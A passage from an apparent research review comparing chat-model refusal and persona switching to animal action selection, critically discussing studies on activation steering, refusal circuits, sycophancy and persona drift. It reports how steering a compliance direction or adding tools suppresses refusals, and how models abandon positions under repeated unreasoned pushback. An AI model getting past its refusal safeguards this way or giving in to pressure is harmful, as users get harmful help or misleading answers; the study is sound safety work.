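A persona doesn't seem to displace the assistant, either. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma 3 4B into thousands of narrower features and compared the default assistant with four personas: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. Features tied to the assistant's habits stayed active in all four. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona. Characters in stories the model wrote showed almost none of this activity. The researchers conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds an immersed state and its own content. They found the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

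The researchers did find some opposition between narrative and assistant features. Suppressing any of eleven features for vivid narrative made the model sound more like the assistant. Suppressing an assistant feature brought out narrative in only four cases, and the effect was weaker and less consistent, so the researchers attribute the opposition mainly to the narrative features. Mutual inhibition would lead us to expect more even effects in the two directions.

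One of the eleven features also resembles a switch. It fired in 7.7% of ordinary assistant samples and in over 90% of samples for every persona, with similar strength each time. But it was active on only 1–3% of tokens, mainly where a user had just asked for a story or a role. A related feature stayed active while the character spoke. The researchers don't claim that these two features fully account for the model's personas.

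### What a compliant persona does to refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied persona and refusal together in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They derived what they call a compliant persona by contrasting the model instructed to answer fully and directly with the model instructed to withhold and evade. For refusal, they contrasted 450 harmful requests with 450 harmless ones. They then gave each model 313 harmful test requests and intervened in its activations while it replied. A program counted a reply as a refusal if its first 500 characters contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

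| Intervention | Llama, % refused | Qwen, % refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Persona added at 20, removed at 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Persona added at 20, removed at 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Persona added at 20, removed at 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Persona added at 20, removed at 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Persona added at 20, random direction removed at 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |
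| Persona added at 20, refusal added at 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Persona added at 20, refusal added at 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Persona added at 20, refusal added at 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 70.0 |

The drop from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama is very large. The recovery to 96.8% is less impressive than it looks, because Zhong and Li removed the direction at the layer where they had just added it:

$$(h + \alpha v) - \langle h + \alpha v, \hat v\rangle \hat v = h - \langle h, \hat v\rangle \hat v$$

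The added part, $\alpha v$, cancels completely, leaving the unsteered model without its original component along $v$. So we can conclude from the 96.8% that Llama's ordinary refusals don't need that component, but we learn little about how a persona suppresses refusal. Removal at layer 18 was bound to fail because it came before the addition.

Layer 22 is a better test because two layers had already processed the steered activations by then. Removing the persona direction there still brought refusals back to 85.9%. At layer 24, removal restored only about half of them, presumably because the effect had spread to other directions. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect, which shows that removing just any direction doesn't restore refusals. But this is a weak control, because a random direction among thousands contains almost none of what the experimenters added.

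Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes refusal first, and that the persona then controls whether refusal reaches the output. Their main evidence for this order is that adding refusal at layer 14 didn't help, while adding it at layer 22 partly did. An earlier paper, *Who's asking?* (2024), also reports that safeguards act late in the computation, and that a model's representation of its user affects refusal.

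There are two problems with the inference. First, Zhong and Li added the persona at layer 20, so it could only act from there on. A persona that comes from a prompt is present from the first layer and could change how the model reads the request. Second, when they added refusal at layer 14 in Llama, 95.8% of the replies were flagged as harmful by at least one of two automated classifiers, but another judge gave the replies an average of 0.01 on a scale of leaked harmful information from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a separate failure. If so, the fact that it didn't restore refusal isn't good evidence of where the persona acts.

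The compliant persona is also an unusual one, with no name, job or history. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so adding it isn't much like moving the model towards or away from its default character. One side of the contrast consisted of instructions to withhold, several of which told the model to refuse, so a direction leading away from them could be expected to reduce refusals. That direction may be closer to a tendency to answer than to a character, in which case the experiment is more about answering and refusing than about persona and refusal.

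### Whether this is competition or a gate

The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li point out that the persona therefore can't simply be refusal with the sign reversed, which would give −1. The two could still compete, even though their directions are nearly at right angles. In the animal models, hunger and thirst are separate quantities that compete because one lowers the other over time. Similarly, two drives in a network could lie at right angles at layer 20 and still inhibit each other through later layers.

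Comparing more and less harmful requests is a better way to tell the accounts apart. Suppose the model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 3, and the signal is 8 for a very harmful request and 5 for a milder one. If a persona inhibits refusal by subtracting 4, the signals become 4 and 1, and the model still refuses the very harmful request. If the persona is a nearly closed gate that lets through a tenth of the signal, the signals become 0.8 and 0.5, and the model refuses neither request. Zhong and Li used one steering strength and didn't sort the requests by how harmful they were, so their results fit both accounts.

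Even if the persona subtracts from the refusal signal, mutual inhibition would also require a stronger refusal signal to weaken the persona, so that the model falls out of character. Zhong and Li strengthened refusal but measured only the effects on refusals and harmful content. They found one-way suppression, but their measurements could not have detected suppression in the other direction.

Brooks's fixed priorities would produce one-way suppression, since the lower layers of the robot's controller couldn't interrupt the higher ones. This closely resembles the persona gate, but under a fixed order every persona would have to outrank refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal research note, describes a persona that had the opposite effect. Claude Haiku 3.5 normally gives the square root of 27, but when a system prompt told it that it was a preschool student, it replied that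 it didn't know. The researchers traced this partly to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" response. This is only one prompt, and the reply isn't a safety refusal, but it shows that a persona can promote declining as well as suppress it. In terms of drives, a persona may act more like a cue that changes the strength of refusal than like a competing drive.

A central switch would receive competing signals from many modes and activate one of them. The nearest candidate, described in Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026), is much more limited. Frank searched three models for the parts that turn the detection of a sensitive or harmful request into a refusal. In each, one attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens, seemed to trigger a series of later ones. Frank calls this head a gate, but disabling it alone had little effect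 in Phi-4-mini, which refused 33 of 33 requests before any intervention and 32 of 33 afterward. Disabling ten heads spread over several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. People who didn't know the conditions scored the replies, so these counts are better evidence than automated ones. They suggest that control over refusal is spread across the network.

Some chat models also show what looks like inhibition. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and several Indian languages. It detects harm in its middle layers but assembles the refusal in its last ones, where one component pushes towards refusing and another pushes against it. Halving the opposing component made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had been answering, with little loss of fluency. A second, unrelated model had a similar pair. But Kompella and Mahajan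 don't show that the opposing component promotes answering or any persona, so it could inhibit refusal without being part of a competing drive.

They also found that refusal develops over many tokens. The effect of strengthening the harm signal in a single pass through the network faded within about two layers. When they strengthened it at every token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. This repetition wouldn't be necessary if a switch decided whether to refuse once, before the first word.

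A central selector also needs a common scale for comparing unlike options. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a possible one, a direction that tracks which of two tasks the default assistant prefers. Steering along this direction under six personas raised the chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95% on average. We would expect this result if the personas shared a scale of preference, but the choices were between tasks, and nobody has shown that refusal competes on the same scale.

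### Replies that were neither refusals nor harmful

After steering, Llama refused 1.6% of the 313 requests and answered 42.2% with replies that the classifiers judged harmful. Zhong and Li call the other 56.2% of replies degenerate and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic. If that is right, these replies could be failures of what Redgrave and colleagues call clean switching. Robots can fail in this way. In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006) report that their robot's behaviour began to disintegrate when several actions had strong support at once, much as animals' behaviour does in a conflict.

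But nobody measured whether those replies were incoherent. Zhong and Li's program labels a reply "degenerate" when it contains no refusal phrase and neither classifier flags it. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies fell into this class. Some of these may have been sensible replies that avoided the question. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that weakening refusal in another model, Gemma 2 9B, turned all-out refusals into 75% refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither. A deflection might call the request dangerous and discuss the law without saying "I can't", so Zhong and Li's program would miss it. They also cut replies off at 150 tokens, so some may have ended before reaching anything a classifier would flag.

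Where the text really was garbled, damage from steering is a simpler explanation than a conflict between drives. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that a network's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that strong steering pushes them outside it, where later layers process them badly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same 313 requests on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. All 313 replies were coherent at the lowest strength reported here, 63 at three times that strength and 4 at five times. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found a similar decline in the two models that Zhong and Li used. The decline began earlier when steering induced an extreme persona than when it pushed towards neutral replies.

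Both steered models stayed fully coherent on 50 harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is, which is evidence against general damage. If steering did garble the replies to harmful requests, the cause may be a conflict with refusal, or the harmless questions may have been easy enough for a slightly damaged model to answer. Adding a random direction of the same size would help to separate these explanations, because it should cause similar damage without favouring compliance. Zhong and Li removed a random direction but didn't add one. The 56.2% is therefore weak evidence for a failure of selection, and an evaluator would learn more by reading the replies.

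### Larger models and ordinary prompts

Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are small, and Zhong and Li say larger models, or ones that reason before they reply, may behave differently. No published study seems to have repeated their experiment on a larger model. Frank compared smaller and larger versions of four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found that the strongest single head had less effect in the larger version of every pair. If the same holds for personas, a gate that occupies a small part of an 8-billion-parameter model may be harder to find in a larger one.

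Refusal may also be too varied for one direction to capture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, although steering along them has similar effects on how often a model refuses.

The best evidence from larger models comes from a study that did not use steering. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters the same harmful requests in different settings. In one, the model talked to the user. In another, it was shown software tools that could carry out the request but was told to reply in prose. In a third, it was told to use the tools. Llama 3.1 70B refused 89.2%, 71.5% and 60.7% of the requests in these settings, and Qwen 3 32B refused 96.8%, 81.1% and 29.5%. Making the tools visible was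 enough to reduce refusals in all eight models. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without visible tools had little consistent effect.

The models still registered the harm, since the researchers could tell harmful from harmless requests by the activations in every setting. But with tools, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. The gap in refusals was largest for the requests that registered as least harmful, and it shrank for the most harmful ones. This fits subtraction, or equivalently a higher threshold, better than a closed gate. It also shows that an ordinary change of context can weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing, without anyone editing the activations directly. Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because the researchers measured refusal by checking for tool calls when the model had tools and by using a judge model when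 it didn't. Tools also aren't a persona, so applying this result to role-play is an analogy.

Where researchers did use role-play prompts, the persona's effect on refusal was harder to undo. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which mainly covers networks designed differently from most chat models, reports that suppressing the direction a role-play prompt had added made the models stop playing the character but did not by itself restore refusal.

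## Dithering between nearly equal options

An animal or machine dithers when it alternates often between options of nearly equal strength and switching has some downside. A chat model may answer a borderline question in one conversation and refuse the same question in another, but this inconsistency isn't dithering. The simulated monkeys in Bryson's *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (2008) alternated between grooming and exploring, but too slowly to count as dithering.

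A chat model might dither when a user who has lost the key to her shed asks ten questions of similar sensitivity about opening the lock. It might answer the first, refuse the second, answer the third, and so on. She would end up with an incomplete method, and the refusals would protect nobody because the other answers would give most of it away. A model could also dither between personas, for example by leaving the smuggling story every second turn to speak as an assistant.

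A justified change of mind can look like dithering. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model dropping a correct answer when the user has offered no new information and correcting a wrong one after seeing evidence. If the user mentions that the shed belongs to a neighbour, a model that stops answering has responded to evidence. The paper's definitions require a known correct answer, which a borderline request often lacks. For refusals, it makes more sense to ask whether the user added anything relevant between the two replies.

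Random token sampling can lead two new, separate conversations into different modes. This variation isn't switching, because neither conversation had an earlier mode to leave.

### How persistence changes the rate of switching

Suppose that on each turn, the rival mode's lead over the current one is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two modes are then equally strong on average. The current mode has a bonus $b$, so the model switches only when the rival's lead exceeds $b$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a switch on any turn is

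$$p = 1 - \Phi(b)$$

and the average bout lasts $1/p$ turns.

| Bonus | Chance of switching each turn | Average bout | Turns spent in the weaker mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 turns | 0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6 turns | 34% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 turns | 48% |

If each switch wastes half a reply, a model with no bonus loses a quarter of its output, and one with a bonus of 2 loses about 1%. But as the last column shows, the model with a bonus of 2 is in the currently weaker mode for nearly half its turns, because the other mode is not far enough ahead to trigger a switch.

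Now suppose refusing is stronger than answering by $m$ on average. A model that is answering switches with probability $p_1 = \Phi(m - b)$, and one that is refusing switches back with probability $p_2 = \Phi(-m - b)$. A full cycle contains two switches and takes $1/p_1 + 1/p_2$ turns on average, so the long-run rate of switching is

$$\frac{2 p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

| Bonus | Equal on average ($m = 0$) | Refusing ahead by 1 | Refusing ahead by 2 |
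|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.27% | 0.006% |

If chat models work like this, they should switch most often on requests near the boundary between answering and refusing, and less often as persistence increases. This prediction comes from the analogy, and the example's numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the lead changes completely from one turn to the next. If a user keeps asking about the same thing in the same way, the lead may hardly change, and even a model with no persistence bonus would then rarely switch.

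Marshall and colleagues describe a hungry and thirsty animal that acts on its stronger drive, which weakens that drive until the two are about equal. A chat model has no obvious mechanism that equalizes its options in this way, so we should expect dithering mainly when the user's requests happen to stay near the boundary between two personas or between complying and refusing.

### How often the same request gets both replies

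Some requests do lie near the boundary. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, mainly studied how an earlier refusal affects a later request, but first checked how stable refusals are. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each. When a model refused a prompt from outside the openly harmful sets, Jordan sent it to that model again in four fresh conversations. Two judge models from other companies labelled every reply, and only replies they agreed on counted. The table covers prompts with at least three counted replies.

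| Model | Prompts | Both refused and answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 (9.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 (10.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 (11.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 (11.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 (15.0%) |

These shares are rough because the judges disagreed most about borderline replies, the ones that matter here. Depending on how Jordan handled the disagreements, the share for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, and the most permissive rule put every model between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore warns against ranking the models. In the main experiment, Sol also often gave identical replies to the same conversation, so four repeats from Sol provide less information than four from most of the others.

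Four repeats can also miss a soft boundary. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, four replies will include both an answer and a refusal only about 34% of the time. Jordan also repeated only prompts that a model had refused at first, so the figures leave out borderline prompts that it happened to answer the first time.

The results show that the boundary is soft for some requests, which meets the first condition for dithering. They can't show whether the second is met, because every repeat was a new conversation. In the worked example, a first reply has no current mode to receive a bonus, so when the modes are equal on average, half of all first replies are refusals regardless of the bonus. Jordan's repeats would therefore look the same for a model that switches every other turn and a model that keeps its first mode for forty turns.

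Jordan also tested what happens when a request moves away from the boundary. The original prompts had drawn mixed replies and asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The rewritten versions asked only for an explanation of the same topic. Of 265 rewritten prompts, the models answered 263 every time, and none drew a mixture of answers and refusals. This result is expected if variation is confined to the boundary, but the rewrites changed the requests substantially, and Jordan didn't test smaller changes.

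### Reversals within a conversation

No published study seems to have counted how often a current model alternates between answering and refusing, or between two personas, in one conversation. The closest studies count changes of opinion. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) assigned models a side on 100 debate questions. The user then objected four times in the same words, without giving a reason. A judge model decided whether each of the five replies was still on the assigned side, so a model could reverse at most four times.

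Qwen2.5-7B switched sides 2.63 times on average, and Llama 3.1 8B 1.94 times. Larger models rarely switched sides, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 0.25 reversals, GPT-4o 0.08 and o3-mini 0.01. All of these models are now old.

Qwen's figure is too high for the kind of dithering in the worked example. A model that tossed a coin every turn to choose its side would reverse twice on average, and any bonus for the current side would lower that number. So something must have made Qwen more likely to switch sides than to stay. The cause is probably the user, who objects to whatever the model has just argued. Once the model gives in, the same sentence becomes an objection to its new position, so a model that always gives in will reverse every turn. When Qwen began on its assigned side, it stayed there after the first objection only 14.5% of the time. That looks more like obedience to the latest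 message than dithering between two evenly matched tendencies.

*FIGS* (2026), which introduces another test of this kind, points out that the user in Hong and colleagues' benchmark never gives the model a valid reason to change its mind. Any change of mind is therefore unjustified, but the benchmark can't show whether the model is dithering or giving in.

A newer benchmark covers longer conversations but can't be used to count reversals. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user insist on a false claim for up to 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted the claim, or failed to correct it in the first place, within five turns in 25 of 100 conversations and within 25 turns in 65. Each conversation stopped at that point, so the results don't show whether the model would have returned to the correct answer. It might have, since models with readable reasoning often still had the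 correct position there when they gave in.

The best available test of the worked example uses moral verdicts. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models 240 short first-person accounts, such as one by someone who poured water on an open wound to clean it, and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. They asked each question 21 times in fresh conversations to find out how close it was to each model's boundary between the two verdicts. Then they replayed the question with one of the model's answers in the history and asked for a final verdict. In some replays the user disagreed before the final verdict, and in others the user added nothing.

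The replays without disagreement show how strongly an earlier answer makes a model repeat it. On some accounts, a model's verdict varied, and the history sometimes contained the verdict it gave less often. A model that ignored this history would switch to its more common verdict about 79% of the time. Across nine models, the actual rate was about 33%. The worked example reproduces both rates with a bonus of about 1.2. With that bonus, a model with evenly balanced modes would switch on about 11% of turns, or once every nine turns.

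This conversion is only a rough illustration, because it treats many models and questions as one. The bonus also needn't be a separate mechanism. When the history contained a verdict without any reasoning, the models changed their verdict about 42% of the time, so some of their tendency to keep it comes from the arguments they had written.

User disagreement had a much larger effect near the boundary. Huang and Zhang compared accounts on which at least 4 of the 21 fresh verdicts differed from the rest with accounts on which all 21 agreed. A fairly confident contrary opinion from the user caused about 40 percentage points more switching in the first group than in the second, and a plain "I don't think your answer is right" caused about 37 points more. *Who Flips?* (2026) similarly reports that models that hedged more in their first answer were more likely to abandon it when challenged.

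This agrees with the prediction about the boundary, but a much simpler theory makes the same prediction. If a model gives whichever verdict passes a threshold, a push of fixed size will change verdicts more often when they start near that threshold, even without competing drives. The pattern also wasn't universal, since Opus 5 didn't move at any distance from its boundary and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict in only 2 of 24,000 replays. Each replay contained only one follow-up, so the study measured the chance of a single switch, not repeated switching. Its results would apply to refusals only if refusals are about as resistant to change as moral verdicts.

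### Changing answers while reasoning

A model might also alternate between options before the user sees anything. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), researchers made models give an answer at successive steps of their reasoning and counted how often the answer changed and soon changed back. They found about three such reversals per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numerical problems, and fewer on tasks that involved tool use or search.

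That is frequent alternation within one reply, but it's unclear whether it wastes any effort. The researchers made the model give each intermediate answer, and if left alone it might have continued in the same direction throughout. A student interrupted during a calculation might also guess differently from one line to the next without wasting any effort. And a model that wavers between options B and C stays in answering mode throughout. To study refusal this way, an experimenter would have to make the model choose between answering and refusing at each step.

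### Products that choose a model for each message

The worked example predicts the most dithering when the bonus is zero. A chat model may never have a bonus of zero, because its earlier replies stay in the transcript and affect later ones. But a company can put a separate selector in front of its models and have it decide afresh for every message.

OpenAI began testing a selector like this in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It made this choice for each message, and the switch was temporary. By October, OpenAI (2025) was instead sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning.

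According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, people complained that these switches overrode the model they had chosen and sometimes paid for. They couldn't turn off the routing or easily tell when it happened. But the complaints don't show how often any one conversation switched back and forth.

Suppose a router scores each message for distress from 0 to 100 and sends anything above 50 to a more careful model. A user writes about a parent's funeral, and six messages in a row score 48, 53, 47, 52, 49 and 54. The router is dithering, because it changes models five times although the messages are about equally sad. Scores of 10, 90, 10, 90, 10 and 90 would also cause five changes, but those wouldn't be dithering because each would follow a real difference between messages.

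Bryson's remedy is a latch, which has two thresholds and a record of whether the drive is currently active. With thresholds of 60 and 40, the router would move the user to the careful model when a score rose above 60 and back when one fell below 40. None of the six funeral messages would cause a switch. Bryson argues that hormones have a similar effect in animals. The electrical signals that control individual movements change within a fraction of a second, but hormones last for minutes or longer, so they can keep an animal on one goal until it has finished.

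A router that chooses a model for each message may still score the whole conversation. If it does, one new message changes the score only slightly, and the router will rarely switch back and forth, even without a latch. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell whether its router works this way. More recently, OpenAI has described training ChatGPT itself to interpret a message in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. That would make the model's replies depend more on the whole conversation, but it isn't clear whether the separate router still chose a model for each message in late 2026.

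Safety filters can cause a similar problem. In Jordan's first round of 7,664 prompts, a separate classifier stopped Opus 5 from replying to 794, while Opus 5 itself refused 790. Jordan treats these blocks as decisions that no earlier turn can change. If a user's requests lie close to the filter's threshold, the conversation could alternate between answers and blocks even though the model would have answered every time. An evaluator who counted the blocks as refusals would wrongly attribute the filter's switching to the model.

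## Hysteresis and the hold of the previous mode

Carry-over is the broadest term for how the past affects a reply. If a story about smuggling makes a model more or less willing to help with a later question about customs, that is carry-over. Persistence is carry-over that makes the current mode more likely to continue. A model that has told two jokes in a row and answers a plain question about train times with a third may be showing it. Hysteresis is a difference between the point at which a model leaves a mode and the point at which it returns. A model shows hysteresis if a user's remarks about a real illness have to become quite serious before it drops a comic detective game, and then much lighter than that before it resumes the game.

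A bonus for the current mode produces all of these effects together, but they can also occur separately. For example, an earlier refusal could make a model more willing to answer the next request, which would be carry-over but the opposite of persistence. No published experiment seems to have tested for hysteresis in persona or refusal by strengthening a cue and then weakening it through the same levels, so the evidence on chat models is mostly about carry-over.

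### Mice that repeat their last choice

Persistence is easier to measure in animals. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) kept 15 mice short of food and water and let them choose between the two over 22 sessions. Each mouse had two spouts at equal distances from its mouth, one for liquid food and one for water. After one odour, the mouse got a drop from whichever spout it licked first, while a different odour meant that neither was available. Each session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both.

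A mouse would choose food many times in a row and then suddenly switch to water before it had completely satisfied its hunger. The mice didn't choose at random, nor did they always serve the larger need, which would have led to regular alternation once the needs were level. The lengths of these bouts fitted a process in which each choice has about a 6% chance of being the last in its bout, however long the bout has lasted. At that rate, an average bout lasts about 16 choices, and slightly more than half of bouts last longer than ten.

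The mice chose water more often when they were thirstier, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one better than its hunger and thirst did. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The researchers measured each need indirectly, by how much food or water the mouse went on to take before it stopped. A better measure of need might have predicted choices more accurately.

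The effort of switching doesn't directly explain these bouts, because the spouts were equally close and the mouse had nowhere to walk. In another version of the experiment, mice could move around but had to cross the chamber even to repeat a choice, and they still chose in long bouts. Perhaps mice evolved this persistence in places where food and water are far apart. An animal can persist even when switching takes almost no extra effort, so the ease of switching for a chat model doesn't rule out persistence.

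Richman and colleagues also made hungry mice thirsty for ten seconds at a time by stimulating neurons that respond to dehydration. Sometimes a mouse switched to water and sometimes it kept eating. The mice continued to choose water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

Recordings from hundreds of neurons at once suggest that the bouts reflect an internal state. In the second before the odour, when the mouse couldn't know whether it was about to get a choice, its brain activity predicted what it would choose. About 20% of the recorded neurons carried some of this information, and no one region seemed to control the switches. The activity predicted the next choice about equally well whether or not the previous trial was rewarded, so it wasn't just an after-effect of the last reward.

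### A state that moves across a landscape

Richman and colleagues compare the animal's goal to a particle moving across a landscape with hollows for eating and drinking. Small random pushes mostly move the particle around within a hollow, but occasionally they carry it over the ridge into the other, and the animal switches. Hunger and thirst affect switching indirectly, by changing the depth of the hollows. Each sip makes the drinking hollow a little shallower.

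Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, give a similar model with an explicit formula. In its simplest form it is

$$\dot\rho = -\frac{1}{\tau}\frac{\partial V}{\partial \rho} + \text{noise}$$

$$V = \rho^2(1-\rho)^2 + a\rho^2 + b(1-\rho)^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the position of the particle, with eating near 0 and drinking near 1. $V$ is the height of the landscape, and $\tau$ sets how slowly the particle moves. The first part of $V$ makes two hollows with a ridge between them. Hunger, $a$, raises the ground away from eating, and thirst, $b$, raises it away from drinking.

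Without noise, the particle stays in its hollow until the hollow disappears. If hunger stays at 0.15, the formula makes the eating hollow disappear when thirst rises above about 0.19. The particle then rolls into the drinking hollow, which disappears only when thirst falls below about 0.07. When thirst is between these values, the animal keeps doing whatever it was doing. The landscape therefore produces hysteresis, although the formula contains no explicit bonus for the current activity.

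Noise can also push the particle across the ridge at random. The average wait grows roughly exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by the variance of the noise, so doubling that ratio from 2 to 4 makes the wait about seven times as long. Random crossings also blur the gap between the switching points. If thirst changes so slowly that the particle crosses many times at each level, the animal spends the same share of its time drinking whether thirst is rising or falling. It may still drink in long bouts, so an animal can be persistent without showing measurable hysteresis.

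Too much noise in this model makes the animal switch all the time, and too little leaves it stuck. Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues add that if both drives are very strong, the two hollows merge into one in the middle, and the animal dithers.

In the landscape model, the state keeps moving while the animal waits, so a longer pause should make a switch more likely, and the mice did switch more often after longer pauses. By contrast, a plain chat model has no state to drift between turns, although the random choice of tokens adds noise while it writes. If the analogy between animals and chat models holds at all, chance differences between two early replies should lead to lasting differences between the conversations, but an hour's pause should change nothing.

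### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured how Gemma, Qwen and Llama moved along the Assistant Axis during conversations. Another model played the user in four kinds of conversation, in which it asked for help with code, asked for help with writing, talked about emotional problems as if to a therapist, or discussed the nature of AI. The researchers ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. Gemma, Qwen and Llama all stayed close to the default assistant in conversations about code and writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones.

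Persistence could produce this drift if each reply started from where the previous one ended and moved a little further out. The user could also produce it by sending increasingly personal messages. To find out what moved the models, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10 percent of the variation in the change from the previous reply (an R² of 0.10).

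Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the assistant persona. The models moved away from it when users told them to stop hedging and reflect on themselves, demanded to know what it was like to be an AI, or confided something painful.

These results count against strong persistence. If a model mostly stayed where it was, the same message would lead to different positions depending on the conversation before it, and the message alone would predict that position poorly. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message.

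However, the user's messages also depend on the conversation. Someone who confides a fear in one message was probably confiding something in the previous one too. Lu and colleagues used only the latest message as a predictor, so it gets the credit for whatever the earlier turns contributed. We can see how much this matters in a simple model:

$$x_t = \lambda x_{t-1} + u_t + e_t$$

The position of reply $t$ is $x_t$, the pull of the user's message is $u_t$, and $e_t$ is random variation. The model keeps a share $\lambda$ of its previous position. We assume that each message's pull depends partly on the previous message's pull, and we set the random variation so that the message predicts position with an R² of 0.65.

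| Share of previous position kept | Correlation between successive messages | R² for position | R² for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

A model with no persistence and a model that keeps half of its previous position can therefore give the same two results, both consistent with what Lu and colleagues found. Much stronger persistence is harder to fit, because a model that kept 90% of its position could reach an R² of 0.65 only if successive messages had a correlation above 0.93. Researchers would need to add the previous position to the regression to tell the two rows of the table apart. The coefficient on the previous position would be 0 in the first row and 0.5 in the second.

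Other work suggests that the current subject has a large influence. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 27B. When the user had no particular personality, the topic category accounted for 53–64% of the variation in the model's traits, measured from its activations. When the user had a marked style, such as irony or diplomacy, the model adopted it without being told to. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models lose an assigned persona faster in conversations about getting a task done than in conversations about the persona itself.

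The result for coding may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that personas drifted across 23 models during long sessions as coding agents, mainly in tone and in how the models described themselves. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift also survived compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a session with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the persona score changed by an average of −0.03, which counted as no change under a criterion set in advance. But adding a single "anchor", a small amount of new text, largely restored the assistant's usual manner.

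Lu and colleagues also used system prompts to put models in the same 275 roles and had them answer ten harmless questions in each, which produced 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening turn with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful second reply. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the position of the first reply accounted for 15–27% of the variation.

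This result doesn't establish that the persona persisted, because the role prompt was still in the input when the model answered the harmful question and could have caused both replies. The particular role also mattered. The demon gave more harmful replies than the angel, although the two are about equally far from the assistant. To test for carry-over, an experimenter could delete the role prompt after the first turn and keep the reply, or keep the prompt and replace the reply with a neutral one.

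### Answering after a refusal

Jordan's main experiment is a better test of carry-over because the final request never changes. It is based on a persuasion technique in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asks the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed. Jordan ran each request ten times per condition on nine models, and counted a request as answered only if two judge models agreed.

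Opus 5 granted the smaller request 65.8% of the time after the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% when asked directly to 1.7% after the larger request.

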